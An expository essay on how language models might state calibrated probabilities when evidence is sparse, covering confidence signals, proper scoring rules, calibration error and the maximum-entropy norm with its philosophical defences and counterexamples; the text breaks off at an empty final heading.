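# How language models should express calibrated probabilities when evidence is sparse

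## What it means for a model to state a calibrated probability

A language model asked how likely it is that a drug will pass its trial, or that a half-remembered line comes from Voltaire, can reply "70%". For this number to be useful, the model should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% turn out to be true. Most research on calibration concerns questions where the model has some evidence, but a model can state a probability just as easily when it has almost none.

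Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Sky & Telescope quotes the astronomer Martin Weinberg's estimate of 200 billion stars, which could be too high or too low by a factor of two or three, so it gives no evidence either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* uses the same example for a proposition on which a person is right to suspend judgment, unlike the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. A model can likewise decline to answer, but the user may insist on a number, or a downstream program may need one. Most people would write 0.5. A model might write 0.5, 0.6 or 0.95, and because nobody will ever count the stars, explaining exactly what would be wrong with 0.95 takes some work.

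### Credences and the possibilities they cover

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard theory, which starts from a state space, a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. For the number of stars, the state space can be "even" and "odd", or the ten possible last digits. A proposition is a set of possibilities, so "the number is even" is the set of last digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Credences in the individual possibilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in its possibilities.

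Evidence eliminates possibilities from this list. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.1 in each last digit, and a reliable statement in the prompt then rules out 7. The credence in 7 drops to zero. The other nine grow by the same factor until they again add up to 1, so each becomes 1/9, and the credence in "even" rises from 0.5 to 5/9, or about 0.56. The statement about the 7 is stated evidence, which means information in the prompt or conversation, as opposed to everything the model learned in training about galaxies and how people write about them.

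These rules allow a credence of 0.95 in "even" and 0.05 in "odd", as they allow any other pair that adds up to 1. The starting value of 0.1 for each digit was a choice.

### Three quantities that go by the name of confidence

Whether language models have credences is an open question. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) defines a model's credence as a probability measure over states of the world, and uses it as a standard of comparison without assuming that any model meets it. Researchers cannot measure credences themselves, and they use the word "confidence" for at least three different quantities that they can measure.

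Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. These token probabilities are the network's direct output. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a good model that receives "New Orleans is in" and puts high probability on "Louisiana" and low probability on "banana". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. This is the probability of a particular text, which is different from a credence in what the text says. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) points out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all mean the same thing. Even if a model puts all its probability on answers that name Paris, that probability is divided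 among the phrasings.

The text before the answer matters even more. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, held each answer fixed, and changed only the text before it. Their token score (the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens) averaged 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability, although the evidence for the answers was presumably the same.

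Measuring how often a model gives each answer avoids the problem of wording. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, then groups the replies by meaning and counts the replies in each group. Farquhar's team drew ten answers per question and grouped two answers together when each entailed the other. The grouping takes judgment. For a question about when a television company launched its digital service, the method counted "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" as different answers, which indicated doubt where there was probably none. The method also assumes, as Matta and colleagues point out, that the spread of sampled answers equals the spread of the model's credence. But the randomness comes from the procedure that picks tokens, and it may not reflect ignorance about the world. A model that had learned to answer "even" to questions about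 parity would give that answer ten times out of ten when asked about the number of stars, despite having no evidence for it.

A stated probability is the number, or the word (such as "probably"), that the model writes in its answer. Much of the literature calls it verbalized confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that users and downstream programs see only the text. Any rule about what a model should tell people is therefore a rule about its stated probability.

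Some methods, such as P(True), mix the signals. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the token probability of "true" relative to "false". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) treats this number as the probability that the answer is correct only if it has been recalibrated on questions with known answers.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers and with probes, which are small classifiers that read the network's internal activations. Across five small Qwen2.5 models, with at most 7 billion parameters, stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with the other signals. The figure may not carry over to much stronger models, but it is enough to show that one signal can't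 be substituted for another without checking.

### Confidence in an answer, and the probability of a claim

In most of these experiments, the model answers a quiz question and then estimates how likely its own answer is to be right. Kim and Kang used a typical prompt, requesting "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". A user who asks how likely a drug is to pass its trial instead wants the probability of a claim about the world that the user has chosen.

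When a question has two possible answers, a model's confidence in one determines the probability of the other. If it answers "odd" with confidence 0.6, the probability of "even" is 0.4. But if it guesses "4" for the last digit with confidence 0.1, that doesn't specify how to divide the remaining 0.9 among the other nine digits. Confidence in the likelier of two options should also never be below 0.5, whereas the probability of a claim can be any number from 0 to 1. Psychologists have long used both tasks with people. McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues (2001) contrast judging the single statement "absinthe is a liqueur" with choosing whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone.

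Strictly speaking, a model's confidence in an answer is also a credence, but in a claim about the model, namely that the reply it just gave is correct. A good record of judging its own replies to thousands of trivia questions is weak evidence about what probability the same model will state for the stars.

A smaller body of work studies the probabilities models state directly about the world. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) has a model give a probability for each possible state and, in a separate conversation, choose an action. If the stated probability is the model's real belief, the action should give no further information about the true state once the probability is known. If a model gives a 0.5 probability of illness but recommends treatment in exactly the cases where the patient turns out to be ill, it had information that the 0.5 left out. *Beliefs and Behavior in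 Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from many responses and measures how much of that belief's predictive performance a single stated probability recovers. The share is over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones. That's encouraging for strong models, but predictive performance depends on having some information to predict from, and a model has none about whether the number of stars is odd or even.

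### Measuring calibration, and two proper scores

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of claims that were true, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in the bin. Suppose a model states 0.9 for ten claims and 0.6 for another ten, and six of each ten are true. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.15.

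The Brier score and logarithmic loss can each score a single forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Logarithmic loss is −ln p if the claim is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. Lower is better for both.

| Stated probability | Brier score, claim true | Brier score, claim false | Log loss, claim true | Log loss, claim false |
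|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The Brier score and the logarithmic loss differ at extreme probabilities. If a model assigns probability 1 to a false claim, its Brier score is 1, the worst possible, while its logarithmic loss is infinite.

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual credence. If its credence is q and it reports p, its expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the squared term, which is zero when p = q. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the same identity to prove that the ideal confidence to state is the probability of being correct, given the question and the answer.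 The expected logarithmic loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is zero only at p = q, where the loss is lowest. For example, if a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 reports 0.9 instead, its expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.25 and its expected logarithmic loss rises from 0.61 to 0.76.

Some reasonable-looking penalties don't behave this way. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster's expected penalty is 0.42 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1, so it does best by claiming certainty.

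An experimenter can pay people according to a proper score to give them a reason to report honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. Proper scores can still be used to evaluate a model's reports. But under a proper score, a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual credence, even if the evidence doesn't support that credence. For example, a forecaster whose credence that the number of stars is even is 0.95 minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 0.95.

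### Why calibration leaves the sparse case open

We can't use calibration to judge that 0.95 either, because calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts. A single forecast of 0.95 is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated, and for the stars we will never even learn the outcome.

Calibration is a weak requirement, even over a large collection of questions. A model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and states 0.7 every time has a calibration error of zero. Matta and colleagues use this constant forecaster to show that a perfectly calibrated model can give no information about any particular question. Suppose another model also gets 70 right, but states 0.9 on fifty questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.5 on the other fifty, of which it gets 25 right. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but it is more useful. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.17, compared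 with 0.21 for the constant forecaster.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy's standard breakdown of the Brier score explains the 0.04. The score equals the calibration error (in its squared form, called reliability), minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on how often the answers are right. Resolution measures how far the success rates in the different bins spread around the overall rate, and it is zero for the constant forecaster. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses that forecaster as its benchmark. The forecaster's Brier score on the paper's data is 0.16, so a method that scores above 0.16 does worse than repeating the average.

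Real models can come close to this. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals, 28% of the answers were right. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near the base rate. Agreement among samples had twice the resolution and a lower Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stating 0.28 every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.20.

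Averaging over a collection of claims also hides errors on rare cases. Suppose a model has no real evidence on 20 out of 1,000 claims. It gives each of the 20 a probability of 0.9, but only half are true. If the model is perfectly calibrated on the other 980, the 20 bad forecasts add only 0.008 to its expected calibration error, which is easy to miss.

One remedy is to test the model only on questions with sparse evidence. This works for parity: if half of the counts in the collection are even, stating 0.95 for "even" gives an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.45, while stating 0.5 gives 0.25. So 0.95 is the worse answer, provided one knows that about half of such numbers are even. The relevant frequency is obvious for star counts but not for some other questions, such as whether the object in a closed box is red. The share of true claims in a collection of questions like that depends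 on who wrote them and which colours they chose to ask about.

Calibration, proper scores and the arithmetic of credences are not enough to determine which probability to state. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two camps. Subjective Bayesians permit any starting credences that are consistent with each other, including 0.95 for "even". Objective Bayesians also require people to avoid bias, roughly by spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

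The maximum-entropy norm is one candidate for such a rule. A model following it considers all the probability distributions over the state space that fit the stated evidence and reports the one with the highest Shannon entropy. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the norm with a die about which nothing else is known, where each face gets a probability of 1/6. For the stars, the norm gives "even" a probability of 0.5. If the prompt rules out a last digit of 7 and the state space is the ten digits, the probability of "even" becomes 5/9.

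## The formal case for choosing the least extreme probabilities

For the number of stars, symmetry alone gives the maximum-entropy probabilities, because nobody has a reason to favour one last digit over another. But some evidence, such as the average of a long run of dice throws, breaks the symmetry, and finding the least extreme probabilities that fit it then requires some mathematics. Showing that anyone should report those probabilities requires a separate argument.

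### Entropy with two outcomes and with four

For a distribution that gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to n possibilities, the Shannon entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ),

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. The quantity −ln pᵢ is the logarithmic loss of a forecaster when possibility i turns out to be true. Entropy is therefore the average loss that a forecaster expects from reporting its own credences. If it is certain of one possibility, it expects no loss and the entropy is 0. The entropy is highest for the uniform distribution, where it equals ln n.

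With two outcomes, the entropy depends only on p, the probability of one of them. It is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0 at 1, and the curve is symmetric about 0.5. The norm therefore picks the permitted value nearest to 0.5. If all we know is that a drug's chance of passing its trial lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the norm gives 0.5. If the range is 0.7 to 0.8, it gives 0.7, the edge of the range, which some critics find hard to accept.

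Jon Williamson, in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2023), gives an example with four outcomes, where the only evidence is that the first has probability 0.1. The other three share the remaining 0.9. If two of them have unequal shares, moving a little probability from the likelier outcome to the less likely one raises the entropy, because the slope of −p ln p is −ln p − 1, which is larger when p is smaller. This remains true until the shares are equal, so the norm gives each of the three outcomes 0.3.

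### Evidence about an average

Suppose the evidence gives the average F of a quantity whose value is f(i) for possibility i, such as the number of spots on face i of a die. The task is to maximise H subject to two constraints: the pᵢ must sum to 1, and the pᵢ f(i) must sum to F.

The standard technique, Lagrange multipliers, adds each constraint to the entropy with an unknown constant in front:

H + λ(Σ pᵢ f(i) − F) + μ(Σ pᵢ − 1).

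At the maximum, the slope of this expression is zero in every pᵢ, which gives

−ln pᵢ − 1 + λ f(i) + μ = 0, and so pᵢ = exp(μ − 1) × exp(λ f(i)).

The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every possibility, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. The solution is therefore

pᵢ = exp(λ f(i)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(λ f(j)) over all the possibilities j.

If the constant λ is zero, the distribution is uniform, and if it is positive, possibilities with a higher f(i) are more probable. Its value must make the average equal F, and a computer usually finds it by trial and error. Leclercq works through the same steps in *Maximum entropy principle* for a die that averages 4, but with the opposite sign for λ. Jaynes (1968) shows in *Prior Probabilities* that when the evidence consists of several averages, the exponent has one term for each.

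Only one distribution that fits the constraints can have the highest entropy. If two tied, the distribution halfway between them would also fit the constraints and would have higher entropy than either.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes illustrated the method with a die in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. As Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* presents the problem, someone has thrown a die many times, and we learn only that the average was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. We then have to assign a probability to each face on the next throw. The solution has λ ≈ 0.371, which makes each number about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower number. The table compares this solution with two other distributions that average 4.5.

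| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaynes's solution | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |
| Straight line | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |
| Faces 3 to 6 only | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The last row is easy to reject because it implies that the die never lands on 1 or 2, and no evidence supports that. The straight line, where each face is 0.057 more probable than the one below it, looks reasonable. Its entropy is only slightly lower than that of Jaynes's solution, and we need a reason to care about entropy in particular to prefer the exponential curve.

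### From Laplace to Williamson

Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of all cases, provided we are equally undecided about each case. This became known as the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when the evidence gives no reason to prefer any of them. The principle covers a die about which we know nothing, but it gives no answer for a die whose rolls average 4.5, because that average is a reason to prefer the high faces.

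Claude Shannon introduced his entropy in 1948 for the study of communication. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes came across Shannon's work as a graduate student and thought it as important to physics as Paul Dirac's equation for the electron. In 1957 he proposed maximising entropy as a general principle of inference and showed that it reproduces the standard formulas of statistical mechanics. If f(i) is the energy of a physical state and we know only the average energy, the exponential solution is the one physicists already used for a system at a fixed temperature. Jaynes called the maximum-entropy distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information" and thought that using any other would mean assuming information we don't have.

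By 1968, Jaynes was basing the case on a requirement of consistency: two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Subjective Bayesians reject this requirement. It also doesn't determine which probabilities the two people should share, so they could both adopt the straight line.

Jaynes restricted the method to what he called testable information, which is information that any proposed distribution can be checked against. "The average is 4.5" is testable. His example of untestable information is that a certain Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might be greater than 100. If Jones is a good judge, his pleasure is evidence, but it doesn't rule out any particular distribution. Much of what people write in a prompt is also untestable. If a user mentions that the doctor looked worried, that is evidence about the diagnosis, but the method can't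 be applied to it until someone translates it into a constraint.

Jaynes also did not claim that the resulting numbers were reliable predictions. In one of his examples, an impurity atom can sit at many sites in a crystal, and experiments show that the cosine of an angle that depends on the site averages 0.3. The norm gives an estimate of 0.48 for the squared sine of that angle, barely below the 0.50 it gives without the experiments. The squared sine ranges from 0 to 1 and its standard deviation is 0.35, and Jaynes concluded that no accurate estimate was possible.

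The philosopher Jon Williamson has developed the idea into a general theory of rational belief with three norms:

- **Probability.** Credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in "even" and also 0.6 in "odd", and will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the number is even and 60 cents for the same ticket on odd. They spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the number is.
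- **Calibration to known chances.** Credences should match physical probabilities as far as the evidence reveals them. If we know that a stack of playing cards is a complete deck, our credence that the next card is a club should be 0.25. In this sense, even a single credence can be calibrated.
- **Equivocation.** Within the limits set by the other two norms, credences should be as even as possible across the basic possibilities. Williamson measures evenness by entropy.

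When the evidence is a sample, the answer depends heavily on the calibration norm. Williamson would first turn the sample into a confidence interval for the chance and then maximise entropy within the interval. Suppose 75 out of 100 similar drugs passed their trials. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.83, so maximising entropy gives 0.66, while a 99% interval would lower the answer to about 0.63. If the sample is three passes out of four, the 95% interval includes 0.5, so the answer is 0.5, the same as with no trials. The maximum-entropy norm doesn't determine which confidence level to use.

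When the evidence only rules out possibilities, there is no need to maximise entropy. Williamson reports that ordinary Bayesian updating from equal credences gives the same result in such cases, and the 5/9 in the stars example was calculated that way.

### Arguments from counting and consistency

Jaynes defended the norm partly by linking it to frequencies. Among all possible sequences of 1,000 throws that average 4.5, the number with a given set of frequencies grows roughly as exp(1,000 × H). The exponential solution has an entropy of 1.614 and the straight line 1.595, and this small difference means that tens of millions of times as many sequences have the exponential frequencies as the straight-line ones.

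This is a good reason to prefer the exponential solution if every sequence of throws was equally likely before we learned the average. But that assumption is the principle of indifference again, applied to sequences instead of faces. Someone who doubts the principle for faces has no obvious reason to accept it for sequences.

The axiomatic arguments are meant to avoid this circularity. In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson asked what conditions a method of turning constraints into probabilities must meet to be consistent. It should give a single answer that doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the problem. If we have separate information about two separate systems, we should get the same result whether we treat them one at a time or together. The same should hold for separate information about different subsets of the possibilities. Shore and Johnson proved that, among methods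 that optimise some function of the probabilities, only maximising entropy (or something equivalent) meets these conditions when we start from a uniform distribution. Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská reached the same conclusion in 1990 without assuming that the method optimises anything. Their principles included that renaming the possibilities or adding irrelevant information should not change the answer, and that tiny changes in the evidence should not change it abruptly.

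The condition about separate systems rules out the straight line. Among all distributions that average 4.5, the straight line has the smallest sum of squared probabilities. Minimising this sum is another way to spread probability out, and with no constraints it also gives the uniform distribution. Suppose that drug A has a 0.7 chance of passing its trial and drug B has a 0.2 chance, and we know nothing about any connection between them. Maximising entropy gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 that both pass, which treats the trials as independent. Minimising the sum of squares gives 0.2. Since B's total chance of passing is only 0.2, this makes A certain to pass if B does, even though we had no evidence of any link between the trials.

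That is a serious objection to the rival method, but it doesn't show that independence is right. As Williamson notes, a maximum-entropy distribution makes claims independent whenever no evidence connects them, and in practice there may be a connection that nobody has mentioned. If ten drugs each have a 0.5 chance of failing, the norm gives a probability of about 0.001 that all ten fail. If they all rely on the same mistaken theory of the disease, the true chance could be close to 0.5. So the axioms support the norm only if we accept that claims should be treated as independent when we have no evidence of a connection, which can produce very confident answers about joint claims from very little evidence.

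### The argument from caution

In earlier work, Williamson also argued for equivocation on the grounds that extreme credences tend to prompt risky actions. A doctor who is 95% sure that a patient has a disease may start a dangerous treatment, while a doctor who is 60% sure will probably order another test. If the evidence permits any credence from 60% to 95%, adopting 60% avoids a risk that the evidence doesn't require.

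The argument assumes that moderate credences lead to safer actions, but whether they do depends on the stakes. Consider an investment that pays back four times the amount invested if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so that its expected return is positive when the chance of success is above 0.25. Suppose the evidence puts that chance between 0.1 and 0.4. The norm gives a credence of 0.4, the permitted value nearest to 1/2, and an investor who goes by expected returns would invest. A more extreme credence of 0.1 would lead the same investor to keep the money. Williamson's claim is plausible as a generalisation about how people act, but it is empirical and has exceptions.

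The doctor could also act cautiously without choosing a particular probability. She could keep the whole range from 0.6 to 0.95 in mind, as defenders of imprecise probability recommend, and choose a treatment that works tolerably well across it.

### The argument from worst-case loss

Another argument for the norm uses the logarithmic loss. Suppose a forecaster wants to limit its expected loss in the worst case the evidence permits. In the stars example, a report of 0.5 for "even" gives a loss of 0.69 whether the number is even or odd. A report of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 if the number is even and 3.00 if it is odd. By this argument, 0.95 is wrong because it exposes the forecaster, without any evidence, to a large loss that it could have avoided.

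In the four-outcome case, the evidence fixes the chance of the first outcome at 0.1 but not how the remaining 0.9 is divided among the other three. The table compares the report that follows the norm with another report that fits the evidence. Each entry is a report's expected logarithmic loss if the true chances are those in the left-hand column.

| True chances | Report (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | Report (0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2) |
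|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | 1.31 | 0.85 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0) | 1.31 | 1.68 |

The report that follows the norm has an expected loss of 1.31 whatever the true chances of the other three outcomes. Any other report has a higher expected loss in its worst case. If it gives the first outcome 0.1 but divides the rest unevenly, at least one outcome gets less than 0.3, and the expected loss exceeds 1.31 if that outcome's true chance is 0.9. Changing the 0.1 doesn't help, because the logarithmic loss is proper and the forecaster knows that the first outcome's chance is 0.1.

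The same reasoning works for the die. With the exponential solution, the loss when face i comes up is −ln pᵢ = ln Z − λ f(i). The expected loss is therefore ln Z − λF, or 1.61 for this die, for every set of true chances with average F. Any other report has an expected loss above 1.61 if the true chances are those of the exponential solution, because under a proper score the best report is the true one. So no other report can match the norm's worst case. The straight line's expected loss can be as high as 1.94, if the die lands on 1 with chance 0.3 and on 6 with chance 0.7.

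Williamson states the general theorem, which extends a result by the mathematician Flemming Topsøe. He and Jürgen Landes have also tried to derive all three of his norms from worst-case loss, instead of arguing separately for the laws of probability and for equivocation. Landes and Williamson (2015) conclude in *Justifying Objective Bayesianism on Predicate Languages* that worst-case expected loss can provide most of the justification.

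The argument depends on the choice of loss. If the loss is the Brier score, with the squared errors summed over all six faces, the same reasoning leads to the straight-line solution. Its worst-case expected score is 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the exponential solution. So anyone using the argument to defend maximum entropy has to explain why the loss should be logarithmic.

Williamson argues that a forecaster usually doesn't know what decisions will depend on its credences, so it needs a default measure of loss. He lists five conditions for the default. First, the loss is zero when the forecaster is certain of the truth. Second, the loss rises as the probability given to the truth falls. Third, it depends only on that probability, not on how the forecaster divided the rest. Fourth, losses on independent questions add up. Fifth, the loss for a given claim doesn't depend on which alternatives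 are listed beside it. Only the logarithmic loss, up to a constant factor, satisfies all five. The Brier score breaks the third condition because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the false alternatives.

For many decisions, it matters how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers. If a patient has pneumonia, a doctor who gave the remaining probability to another infection that needs the same antibiotic has made a less serious mistake than one who gave it to a broken rib. Williamson can reply that this is knowledge about a particular decision, and that the default is for when we lack it. A language model answering a stranger is often in that position, since the user may not have explained what the number is for.

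The argument also depends on judging reports by their worst-case expected loss. In the four-outcome example, the report (0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2) has a lower expected loss than the least extreme report whenever the true chance of the second outcome is above about 0.4. A forecaster with a hunch that the second outcome is likely will therefore expect to do better by following the hunch. To say that it should ignore the hunch, we have to hold that credences without evidential support shouldn't count in the calculation, and much of the disagreement between objective and subjective Bayesians is about whether they should.

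The theorem also needs a fixed list of basic possibilities, and a different list can give different answers. Williamson takes the possibilities from the language the forecaster uses to describe the world. This is harder when the language can express claims about infinitely many things, because there is no uniform distribution over infinitely many possibilities. He therefore compares distributions on larger and larger finite parts of the language. The worst-case theorem still holds when the evidence consists of constraints on finitely many simple claims.

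In such a language, a credence of 0.7 that all swans are white, with no other evidence, leads to a credence of 0.85 that any particular swan is white (0.7 plus half of the remaining 0.3). With no evidence at all, each swan has an independent probability of 1/2 of being white, so the probability that the first n swans are all white is 1/2ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the norm gives "all swans are white" a probability of exactly 0 if there are infinitely many swans.

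## Counterexamples to the maximum-entropy norm, and the replies

Most of the best-known counterexamples to the maximum-entropy norm start from its dependence on a list of possibilities, or come back to it.

### The book and the cube

Suppose a closed box contains a book and we know nothing else about it. If we list its possible colours as "red" and "not red", the norm gives "red" a probability of 1/2. If we list them as "red", "blue" and "some other colour", it gives 1/3. With red among nine named colours, plus "some other colour", it gives 1/10. Each list partitions the same possibilities differently, and nothing we know about the book favours one partition over another.

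John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1921 that switching between partitions leads to contradiction. Someone who considers red or not red, then blue or not blue, then black or not black, gives each color a probability of 1/2, and the three add up to 1.5. Keynes's remedy was to spread probability only over possibilities that can't be divided further. That works for the faces of a die but not for colors, because red divides into scarlet and crimson, and scarlet into finer shades.

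The worst-case argument for the norm doesn't settle which partition to use. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster scored on whether the book is red minimizes its worst-case loss by reporting 1/2, while one scored on which of three colours it is should give red 1/3. Grunwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, also interprets the norm as a strategy in a game. He uses this to distinguish different ways of applying maximum-entropy distributions, and argues that the distinction avoids the problem in many cases. If a game specifies which outcomes will be scored, it also specifies the partition. But a user may ask a model whether the book is red and then use the answer for something else, such as guessing its exact colour.

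The problem is worse for continuous quantities. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 feet, and we want the probability that the next cube has an edge shorter than 1 foot. If we spread probability evenly over lengths from 0 to 2 feet, the answer is 1/2. But a cube has an edge shorter than 1 foot exactly when its faces are smaller than 1 square foot. Face areas run from 0 to 4 square feet, so an even spread over areas gives 1/4. An even spread over volumes gives 1/8.

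Jaynes replied to problems of this kind by looking for an invariance requirement. If we have no reason to prefer feet to metres, our probabilities shouldn't depend on the unit. For an edge of length x, the density that meets this requirement is proportional to 1/x, which gives every doubling of the edge the same probability. It also gives the same probabilities whether we work with lengths, areas or volumes. Suppose the factory makes edges from half a foot to 2 feet. An edge of 1 foot is one doubling from each end, so the probability of a shorter edge is 1/2. An area of 1 square foot is two doublings from each end, so the probability of a smaller area is also 1/2.

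In van Fraassen's example, however, the edge has no minimum length. There are infinitely many doublings between 0 and 1, so no density of this form adds up to 1. With a minimum of 0.01 feet, the probability of an edge below 1 foot is 0.87, and with a minimum of 0.001 feet it is 0.91. The invariance requirement removes the conflict between length and area, but the answer now depends on the size of the smallest cube, which we don't know.

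Another proposal, from the philosopher Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, is a partial solution based on explanatory priority. Huemer argues that we should spread probability evenly over the quantities that explain the others. If the factory sets a saw to some length and the volume follows from that, we should be indifferent over lengths. If it pours some amount of metal into an adjustable mould, we should be indifferent over volumes. This seems to me a good way to use knowledge of how the factory works, but we can't apply it without that knowledge.

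Williamson, who takes the possibilities from the forecaster's language, argues that this dependence is relatively harmless. Languages evolve to help people describe and reason about the world efficiently, so he regards a language as implicit evidence about the world. He has also shown that changing the language generally leaves the probabilities of existing claims unchanged if the new language only adds predicates and the evidence consists of finitely many simple claims. For example, if we add the unrelated claim "the book is heavy", the two possibilities become four with a probability of 1/4 each, and "red" keeps its 1/2. Landes and Masterton (2017), in *Invariant Equivocation*, distinguish this property, language invariance, from complete independence of representation, which they consider virtually unattainable.

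Jeff Paris, who helped derive the norm from axioms, goes further in *What You See Is What You Get* (2014), listing language dependence among three widely held misunderstandings of maximum entropy. A defender might argue this using the example of a book's colour. In a language with separate claims "red" and "blue", each has a probability of 1/2 until we add that a book can't be both. Three possibilities then remain (red, blue and neither), so the probability of "red" falls to 1/3. The defender can therefore attribute the change to new information rather than to the new word alone. But the information is only that the two colours exclude each other, which is hardly evidence that this book isn't red.

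### Ninety-nine red balls

A bag contains 100 balls, each either red or blue. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, and with no other evidence the norm makes them equally likely. Someone draws 99 balls at random and all of them are red. Only two colourings fit what we have seen, one where the last ball is red and one where it is blue. They started with equal probabilities and still have them, so under the norm the probability that the last ball is red is 1/2, although most people would say it is much higher.

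The answer changes if we partition the possibilities by the number of red balls and treat every number from 0 to 100 as equally likely. The cases of 100 reds and 99 reds then each start with a probability of 1/101, but with 99 reds there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the single blue ball is left until last. After 99 red draws, "all red" is therefore 100 times as likely as "one blue", and the probability that the last ball is red is 100/101.

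The philosopher Rudolf Carnap put both answers into one formula. After r reds in n draws, the probability that the next ball is red is

(r + λ/2) / (n + λ),

where λ controls how slowly the forecaster learns. After 99 reds, λ = 2 gives 100/101, λ = 100 gives about 0.75, and as λ grows without limit the answer approaches 1/2, the same as for equally likely colourings. At λ = 0, the forecaster simply adopts the observed frequency and becomes certain of red. Williamson's complaint is that Carnap gave little guidance on which λ to choose.

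One defence of the answer of 1/2 is that it is correct if nothing connects the balls. If 100 strangers had each coloured a ball without consulting the others, 99 of their choices might tell us little about the last one. A forecaster who started at 0.3 for each ball and treated them as independent would also learn nothing, so the cause would be independence, not maximum entropy. But nobody told the forecaster the balls were independent. It began with every distribution over the colourings, including one that gives "all red" and "all blue" half the probability each, and maximizing entropy led it to one under which the balls are independent.

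Williamson replies that learning from samples belongs to statistics and should happen before anyone maximises entropy. With 99 reds in 99 draws, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of red runs from about 0.96 to 1, so the norm gives 0.96. He regards this separation as an advantage over Carnap's approach, which always assumes that the order of the draws is irrelevant. But the confidence interval also assumes that all the draws share the same chance of red, and this assumption connects the last ball to the other 99. A model that applied the norm directly to a list of colourings would leave this assumption out.

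### Changing credences when evidence arrives

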